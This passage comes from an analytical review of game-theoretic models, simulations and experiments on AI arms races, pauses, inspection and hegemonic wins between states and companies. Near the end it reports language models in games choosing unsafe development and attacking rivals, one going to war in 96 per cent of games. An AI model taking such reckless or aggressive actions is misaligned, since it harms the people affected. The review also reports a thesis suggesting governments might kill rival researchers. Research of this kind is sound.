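A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. A laggard three behind would accept the agreement, but it poses too little threat to make the leader keep its side. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of overtaking would go on researching. If they are less valuable, a laggard far enough behind drops out without a deal, or the leader shares just to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. If they are too valuable, the two sides race however large the gap between them.

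Higher stakes can make the agreement easier to reach. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, the laggard in the example would concede at any gap, but the leader would never share because a race would harm it too little. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, a bigger prize made cooperation harder. The results differ because this agreement prevents the arms race by settling in advance who will win, so the leader does not have to give up the prize.

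An agreement in which the leader shares its knowledge and the laggard does no research of its own does not make a single winner less likely. If the leader stops sharing, the race resumes and either state may win. If the laggard secretly does research, it may overtake the leader while still receiving the leader's knowledge.

That may also be why a laggard would refuse. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual one. The laggard in the knowledge-sharing model accepts that position. It agrees only if second place is tolerable, and a state that expects the leader to dominate it might not believe that any amount of older knowledge is enough.

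A deal in which the leader pays the laggard not to do research can collapse before it starts, though money would seem a simpler form of compensation. Under such a deal the gap grows until the laggard is so far behind that the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would resume racing while it still had a chance. The leader foresees that and stops paying sooner. The knowledge sharing proposed in *The IAEA Solution* avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race. Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, and in some cases they work where sharing does not.

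The agreement can also survive without complete inspection. In one extension, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard may still comply if transformative AI is far away or accidents are severe, since an accident would hurt it and expose its secret programme. In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over knowledge on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but the agreement collapses if bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to hand over on the due date, because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

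The historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union at first proposed only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected to giving up the option for nothing, and several could have built a bomb within about a decade. The final 1968 text promised these states access to civilian nuclear technology in return. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

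That record fits the theory, but it is unclear how much of it the bargain explains. Some states also had security guarantees, and Stafford and Trager cite evidence that civilian nuclear assistance made countries more likely to seek weapons. The leading powers already had the bomb when the treaty was made, whereas an AI laggard would have to stop competing while the leader was still building its decisive technology.

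### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Everything so far assumes that a state would want to race if it could get away with it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a disaster would have to be for a state to prefer a pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and losing control of superintelligence is worth −*C*. As before, a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, and one that pauses has none.

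In the paper's main case, two equal states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent. The paper's formulas give the values of *C* at which each outcome is an equilibrium.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice (%) | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Either both pause or both race | Both pause |
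|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73 | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

Two equal states can sustain a moratorium once *C* reaches 1.6, but only above 8.9 will each pause without assurance that the other will too. Trust matters between these two values, and a moderate lead for one state narrows that range. With a large lead, the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the leader can probably win anyway and the laggard has little other hope of winning.

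The lower threshold for equal states falls from 1.6 to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning. It falls by about as much if luck matters twice as much in deciding who wins. But if racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15 per cent, the threshold rises to 2.9. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, so it is not enough to establish whether governments are above or below the threshold.

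Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters from researchers, polls showing public concern, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park in 2023. This is evidence of growing concern, but it does not measure *C*, because a government can sign a declaration and still consider defeat by a rival almost as bad as a disaster.

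The Just Security article *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. On the moratorium model's figures for equal states, this could be true for two ranges of *C*. If *C* is above 8.9, each country should pause whatever the other does, so an agreement would add little. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each should pause only if it trusts the other to pause, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. An agreement could then prevent a race by creating that trust, but the race would return if the countries stopped trusting each other.

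In this model, a state that pauses still develops superintelligence, but with complete safety, so restraint does not prevent a single winner. If both states race, 85 per cent of contests end with a safe winner and the rest in disaster, whereas all contests end with a safe winner if both pause. The moratorium therefore eliminates arms races but makes hegemonic wins slightly more common, if winning brings hegemony.

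Cheating mainly changes which state wins. In the model, if one of two equal states races while the other pauses, the cheating state wins safely about 70 per cent of the time, the honest state does so 18 per cent of the time, and disaster occurs in the other 12 per cent. The model has only one round, so the honest state cannot respond.

### Inspection that reveals too much

Rival states have seldom agreed to limit their weapons, although inspection would seem to let them cooperate without trusting each other. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman offered an explanation in 2020. As Gan summarises it, the transparency needed to show that a state is complying can also threaten its security.

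The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma show how limited inspection could prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose the probability that inspectors catch a violation in time equals the share of a programme they can see. A state gets 3 if it complies, 5 if it cheats and inspectors miss it, and 1 if it cheats and they catch it. Inspectors therefore have to see at least half of the programme, because below that share cheating has a higher expected payoff than complying.

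Suppose a state would lose 3 in security from complete openness. If it let the other state see half of its programme, it would lose 1.5 and keep 1.5 from cooperation, which is still better than the 1 from a race. If complete openness would instead mean a loss of 5, showing half would mean a loss of 2.5 and leave only 0.5. Both states would then choose to race, although both would have kept the agreement. No level of access works, because less would make cheating profitable and more would expose more secrets.

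Inspectors of AI development might learn the layout of a data centre, which would help a saboteur, or a training method, which would help a competitor. The leader probably has more methods to protect, while a state with few data centres may fear sabotage more. Inspections that counted chips without revealing what they were computing could reduce these risks for both. Inspection can also alarm a laggard if it reveals that the leader has almost finished, as in Tan's model of deployment.

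This account explains why states may never reach an agreement, in which case the race continues as before. They might also sign a weak agreement that limits inspectors' access to protect their secrets. A state that cheated would then be more likely to finish before anyone noticed, so the agreement could reduce visible racing while making a sudden hegemonic win more likely.

### A pause that becomes harder to enforce

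Even affordable inspection may become inadequate. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leader and a follower that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81 per cent of its initial progress, and it has less to copy as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

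The leader could pause alone for those 12 months, but would lose its lead if it paused longer. Some domestic rules would also raise the overall risk while the follower raced. In Gan's scenario, one limit on monthly risk cuts the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent. But the same limit raises the total chance, including the follower's AI, from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late in development and gives a dangerous rival time to catch up.

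If both countries keep the agreement, each gets 2.5. If both race, each gets 1. A breakout, meaning a secret return to development, brings 3.2 if the other country does not respond in time. Gan works out how much monitoring this requires:

1. A country that breaks out gets 1 if the other catches it in time and 3.2 otherwise. It gains nothing if the chance of being caught is at least 32 per cent.
2. The inspectors have 12 months to catch the follower at the start of the pause. A 32 per cent chance over that period requires enough monitoring to produce a finding about once every 31 months on average.
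3. That monitoring costs each country 0.86, which leaves 1.64 from cooperation. This is better than the 1 from racing, so both accept.

But the time inspectors have shrinks from 12 months as chips accumulate during the pause, so monitoring has to become more intensive and more expensive. The table shows the effect when computing power doubles every six months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
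|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when monitoring has used up all the countries' gains from it. The capability gap between the leader's AI and the follower's is no smaller than on the first day, so a government watching only that gap would see no reason for concern.

The time limit on cooperation is sensitive to the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. The limit falls to month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its own programme after a violation, or if computing power doubles every three months. A verified promise by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader extends the limit to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore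 worth more.

In this model, monitoring can also deter cheating without reliably stopping it. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. If both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. A government that wanted to be 90 per cent sure of catching its rival would have to spend more than three times as much on monitoring as it gains from the agreement.

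The agreement delays the race until the pause ends or one side violates it. If the other side notices the violation in time, both race from then on. Otherwise the violator gains sole control, unless there is a catastrophe. An agreement that both sides observe for 18 months therefore reduces the number of races during that period, but the violations that do happen are more likely to produce a single winner than a race.

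That conclusion holds only if a temporary lead can be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first, at month 39.6. The breakout would bring a hegemonic win only if the follower could use its lead before then, for example by turning it into a weapon.

### Equal rivals and believable threats

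A Lawfare article argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest for powerful military technology is. Gan's results suggest that a close contest also makes a truce harder to enforce. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. The two could not start an agreement at the standard monitoring cost, but they could if monitoring cost half as much.

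If the two countries have equal capability, a country that makes any secret progress is immediately ahead. An agreement is then possible only if winning takes more than a small lead. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If it takes six months, the agreement cannot start. When a smaller lead is enough to win, equal rivals want a truce more but find it harder to keep.

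Greater danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. The payoffs above assume that governments see a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario implies 80 per cent. If they saw the higher risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. The rival knows this, so it has no reason to fear being caught. Safety research makes the threat to restart the race believable again after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

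How much a successful pause reduces the danger depends on whether one country or both must finish developing AI afterwards. In the simulation, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can also end the danger from its rival's AI. If both countries have to finish, the chance falls only from 99 to 79 per cent. The first case is safer, but it also gives the country that finishes first more power over the other.

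Gan presents the dates as illustrations because the national payoffs and monitoring costs are assumed. The game covers a single review period, assumes every finding is correct, and leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. It also holds the growth of computing power fixed, although a long pause might discourage investment in chips, giving inspectors more time. The prospect of renewing the agreement could make both countries more willing to comply. False alarms could make them less willing, since a country that wrongly believed its rival had broken out of the agreement might restart development and begin the race itself.

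## What simulations and experiments with many players have shown

In Gan's model, a government that catches its rival cheating restarts its programme or keeps waiting, depending on the payoffs Gan assigned to it. Real people may instead act out of haste, suspicion or generosity. Some researchers therefore run contests between simulated nations, human volunteers or language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) and count the outcomes.

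A simulation or experiment can show the effect of a rule only if it includes contests both with and without the rule. Very few studies include both.

### A cap on military autonomy

The closest study is *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis written at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO. It simulates two fictional nations that build drones and other military robots. It uses system dynamics, a method that tracks stocks such as weapons and personnel, the flows that change them, and the delays in between.

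In Wilmes's model, Nation A starts with the larger economy and the better technology, and it insists on more human supervision of its robots. Nation B is poorer but grows faster and needs fewer operators. Each nation wants more robots when its rival gains them, as in Richardson's equations. Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times without any policy, with starting conditions drawn at random from wide ranges, and 1,000 times for each policy. Each run covers 30 years.

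A run counts as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rises by more than half within five years. This happened in 40 per cent of runs without a policy. In about a fifth of those runs, only one nation's spending rose that much, so requiring it of both nations would lower the figure to about 32 per cent.

Races were more common when both nations reacted quickly to each other. They were also more common when nation B began with weak armed forces but improved its AI quickly, and when nation A's economy grew fast and it spent heavily on robots from the start. These are only tendencies, because the algorithm Wilmes used to find the conditions for a race accounted for only a quarter of the races.

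Wilmes then tested a rule that barred both nations from developing AI beyond level five on a ten-level scale of autonomy. At level five, a machine proposes an action and carries it out only after a human approves. The rule took effect at the start, in year 15, or as soon as either nation reached level five. The last column of the table is derived from the other three.

| Rule | Runs with an arms race (%) | Races that A won (%) | Other runs that A won (%) | All runs that A won (%) |
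|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 40 | 24 | 50 | 40 |
| Cap from the start | 24 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Cap from year 15 | 30 | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| Cap once either nation reaches level five | 32 | 10 | 48 | 36 |

The cap reduced the number of races by between a fifth and two fifths, and A won fewer of the races that remained. But A does better in runs without a race, and the cap made those more common, so A's overall record hardly changed in two of the three versions. Wilmes writes that A wins only a third of runs under regulation, which is worse for A than the thesis's own results table shows. The text also contradicts the table elsewhere, including on whether the fall in races is significant.

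Nation A won fewer races under the cap because it could no longer use better robots to reduce the number it needed. Without an advantage in quality, the nations can compete only in numbers. Less autonomous robots also need more operators, and A uses more operators per robot than B does. A cap that applies to both nations can therefore hurt the leader more.

A nation "wins" in this model if its number of robots times their effectiveness exceeds its rival's in year 30. Every run has a winner, even if the two nations finish nearly tied, and nothing in the model makes a lead irreversible. The thesis therefore shows how a cap affects arms races and who finishes ahead, but not how it affects hegemonic wins.

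The frequency of races also depends on some implausible runs. In about 29 per cent of runs without a policy, at least one nation spent more than 46 per cent of its national income on defence, and all of these runs counted as races. Excluding them would lower the frequency of races from 40 to about 15 per cent. The simulated nations also obey the cap perfectly. Wilmes doubts that real nations would, because inspectors cannot count autonomy the way they count nuclear weapons.

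### Holding a rival back

Wilmes also let A impose one-sided restrictions on B, the laggard. A could cut off B's access to skilled researchers and critical components once B's robots were as good as A's, cut off B's funding once B had as many robots as A, or do both.

| What A restricts | Runs with an arms race (%) | Races that A won (%) | All runs that A won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 24 | 40 |
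| Researchers and components | 35 | 18 | 41 |
| Funding | 14 | 54 | 66 |
| Both | 10 | 87 | 85 |

With both restrictions, arms races became much rarer and A won more than twice as often. When B retaliated with the same restrictions, there were no arms races, and A finished ahead in 97 per cent of runs.

Much of this follows from the definition of a race, since a nation that cannot get money cannot raise its defence spending by half in five years, however hostile it is. In the model, the restrictions also cost nothing and always succeed. Wilmes suggests that a real government might use disinformation campaigns to cut a rival's funding, and might lure away or kill its researchers. The model leaves out the risk that some of these methods could start a war.

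The restriction on researchers and components, the policy that most resembles today's export controls, lowered the frequency of races by only five percentage points and barely changed how often A won.

### Compute caps that never changed

A simulation can include a rule without testing its effects. In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), language models played the companies that developed them: Claude played Anthropic, GPT played OpenAI, Gemini played Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's chat model played DeepSeek.

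Each turn represents a year, and a company can take up to two actions per turn, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's reputation. Panels of other language models check the proposed actions and then score each company on its resources and on how well aligned its behaviour was. A company needs twice the runner-up's score for a "dominant win".

The simulation limits the computing power available for AI to half of the American total and 80 per cent of the Chinese total, and sets a ceiling for the whole world. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L report no runs without these limits, so the effect of the limits is unknown. They varied other events. A partial nationalisation of American computing power, together with state oversight of Chinese laboratories, encouraged companies to accumulate resources. A breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work encouraged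 openness. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L call these effects preliminary and give no counts.

Dozens of runs produced no dominant wins, but each run lasted only three turns, which gave a company little time to double its rival's score. The sample was also small. In 36 runs, for example, a true rate of 2 per cent would produce no wins about half the time. The companies also changed their strategies when the scoring changed, pursuing computing power when resources counted for more and showing restraint when alignment did. A dominant win could therefore mean that a company had become dangerously powerful or that it had behaved unusually well.

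Few simulations count both arms races and hegemonic wins, with and without regulation. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated many competing developers but counted careless development rather than either of these outcomes. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* counts dominant countries but does not include regulation. Wilmes varied a rule and counted races but not hegemonic wins.

### Forty-three role-played races

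Human players can do things that no programmer anticipated. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies, typically from the United States and China. Each turn covers two years. In it, a team chooses where to direct its research and takes up to two other actions of any kind, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice.

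*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, including students, researchers and employees of AI companies, and at least 39 games included people who worked on AI or were training to do so. Three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper, recorded what they had learned from the games. They had filled in documentation forms for only 17 games, so most of the findings are in words such as "few" and "common" instead of numbers.

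Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly, and players often broke those agreements. After a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had worked on verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Asking the question may have encouraged this by reminding players that cheating was possible.

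Governments often began to negotiate only when transformative AI was close, and these talks usually failed to satisfy both sides. In the facilitators' experience, governments had the best chance of success when they built trust over years and then signed a treaty with strict verification.

Several teams often reached transformative AI together on the last turn, partly because a published breakthrough was available to every company at once. Also, one side often led in research while the other led in hacking, so the side better at hacking could steal the other's research just before the end. The players may also have rushed because they knew the game was about to finish.

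When several teams reach transformative AI together, a single hegemon is less likely but a disaster is more likely. The facilitator rolls separately for the safety of each system, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, three systems would all be safe 51 per cent of the time. The facilitators say that teams occasionally gained a decisive advantage through hacking before anyone had built transformative AI.

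In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. For example, China and the Chinese company Tencent might jointly hack Alphabet, Google's parent company, to halt its research or steal the technology. Some conflicts involved troops, and a few involved nuclear weapons. The facilitators think the side that was behind felt justified in attacking because no treaty would protect its independence if the other side won. They came to think that a good outcome often requires guarantees of each state's autonomy. Such guarantees, like the prize sharing Tan argues for, make coming second more bearable.

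Fighting never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their systems hastily. Even in peacetime, no team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. However, no real lives were at stake, and the players may have wanted to see how the story ended.

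Government involvement differed between games. When the American and Chinese governments both stayed largely out of the race, American companies were more likely to finish first, often with too little attention to safety, and China sometimes responded with force. This suggests that leaving companies alone can favour the leader and also provoke its rival. The evidence is weak, because the games did not assign rules to some groups and not to others. Instead, the players chose how far to intervene, and the facilitators decided what followed. The analysis also excludes the later games that gave players a structured set of policies for governing AI.

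Companies usually outpaced regulators, partly because the designers had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

### When the rival cuts corners

Experiments give players less freedom than role-playing games so that researchers can control what each player faces. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers who each played a company developing a technology. The speeds and payoffs per round are the same as in the example from Han and colleagues' race game.

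- In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same moment. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5.
- An unsafe choice also earns 1.4 more in that round, whatever the rival does.
- The race lasts at least five rounds, and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.
- The player who is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100, which the two share if they tie.
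- A winner or tied player may suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk equals the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Only this maximum risk differed between the groups. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but there was almost no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices. The regression estimates suggest that players in the 10 per cent group, which was added later, chose unsafe development more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one figure caption states the opposite.

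The rules of the game help explain why the higher risk had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses safe. A rival who also always chooses safe gets 59, including half the prize. A rival who chooses unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. That rival's expected payoff is 103 if the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 if it is 90 per cent, because the higher maximum adds only about three percentage points to the risk from that one unsafe choice.

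A fine that grows with the number of violations could have the same weakness. If one violation can decide the race, the fine for the first one has to be large. The experiment did not test this, since the players faced a risk of accidents but no regulator, and nobody varied the rules.

The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. The size of this effect is uncertain. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds by only about a third for a player who had just chosen safe. That result narrowly missed statistical significance.

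The evidence about falling behind is more mixed than the title suggests. The table gives the fullest regression's estimate of how the odds of an unsafe choice changed for each step a player was behind.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds per step behind (%) |
|---|---|
| Both players chose safe | +34 |
| The player chose safe and the rival unsafe | +8 |
| The player chose unsafe and the rival safe | −16 |
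| Both players chose unsafe | −19 |

Players who were behind took more risks mainly after a round in which both had been careful. After a round in which both had been careless, the estimate suggests that players who were behind took fewer risks. Only the first estimate was directly tested for significance. It is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out each player's first choice. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

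If the pattern after careful play holds, a one-sided constraint could push a company that had been careful into taking risks to catch up. A rule that lets companies see that their rivals are being careful might help more, because the players seem to have responded to carelessness by being careless themselves.

The experiment also tests the kind of evolutionary model that Han and colleagues use. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed a version with four strategies. It predicts unsafe choices 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent of the time when the risk is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. People showed no such drop between 60 and 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han could reproduce the general pattern of people's choices only by making the simulated players copy success much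 less reliably and experiment more. The boundaries between zones in these models may therefore be much less sharp among real people.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the same two-player race. They compared 60 records of play from each model with those of 340 of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

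GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but similar averages can come from very different behaviour. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and found that people showed all eleven while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A simulation whose players all come from one model may therefore leave out much of the variety found among people, including the unusual players who might start a race or refuse to join one.

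Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. With no description of its character, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose unsafe development 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. A researcher could therefore find that falling behind makes players more reckless or less reckless, depending on a short description in the instructions.

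A model can also play a race without following what is happening in it. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It stated the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test, and stronger models may do much better. Their moves alone cannot show whether they followed the race, because a model can make a plausible choice without doing so.

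In these races, as in the human experiment, the maximum risk of a setback differed between groups, but no regulation limited speed or punished unsafe development.

### Fewer joint attacks, as many lone attackers

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses language models to study war instead of technology. In each round, every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a player is attacking alone, followed by peace, a joint attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

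The study has 320 games, 20 for each combination of four models and four versions of the game. In the basic version, two players cannot communicate and do not know how long the game will last. In the other versions, there is a third player, the players know that there are exactly ten rounds, or they can exchange public messages. The table shows how many games had each outcome.

| Version (80 games each) | Peace | One attacker | Two or more attackers |
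|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 28 | 25 | 27 |
| Three players | 15 | 14 | 51 |
| Known number of rounds | 0 | 28 | 52 |
| Public messages | 46 | 27 | 7 |

Communication reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 42.5 per cent. All of that reduction came from joint attacks, which fell from 27 games to 7. Games with a single attacker rose slightly, from 25 to 27.

If a joint attack is like an arms race and a lone attack is like an uncontested win, letting players talk made races much rarer without reducing wins. Penalizing one state had the same effect in the two-state example. But in this study the players' messages were not binding, and no version of the game punished an attack or limited what players could do, so the study does not show what regulation would achieve.

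Adding a third player had the opposite effect, making joint attacks more common and lone attacks rarer. When players knew when the game would end, war broke out in every game, usually in the first round. This is a reason not to read too much into the rush at the end of Intelligence Rising, since real governments do not know which turn is the last.

### Why model players are weak evidence about governments

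The choice of model often mattered more than the conditions the researchers meant to test. Across all four versions of Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 went to war in 96 per cent of games and Anthropic's Sonnet in 33 per cent. Sonnet never went to war in the basic version, and without it, 87 per cent of those games would have ended in war instead of 65 per cent. The direction of the effects varied less across models than their size did, so the study gives stronger support to the claim that talking reduced war among these models than to the figure of 42.5 per cent.

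Twenty peaceful games played by Sonnet show how Sonnet responds to one set of instructions. They are not evidence from 20 independent governments, so running more games does not solve this problem.

When language models behave as game theory predicts, they may be repeating the theory. In the ten-round version, Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction, the textbook method of reasoning from the last round to the first, and concluded that it should attack at once. Models learn from large amounts of text that may include discussions of these games, so their agreement with game theory supports it less than the same behaviour from people who had never studied the subject. Chupilkin does not claim that the results apply directly to states, and presents the method as a way to explore theories.

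Giving a model the name of a company or country does not make it behave like that company or country. In the simulation of AI companies, the model playing DeepSeek repeatedly became more open and democratic, contrary to the values in its instructions. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L could not explain why.

A group of human volunteers is an imperfect stand-in for a government, but it can reproduce some of the disagreements within one. In Intelligence Rising, presidential elections often distracted the American team. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new government usually disrupted trust and earlier agreements. In Chupilkin's games, a single model made every decision for its side, so no player had to keep a promise that a political opponent had made.
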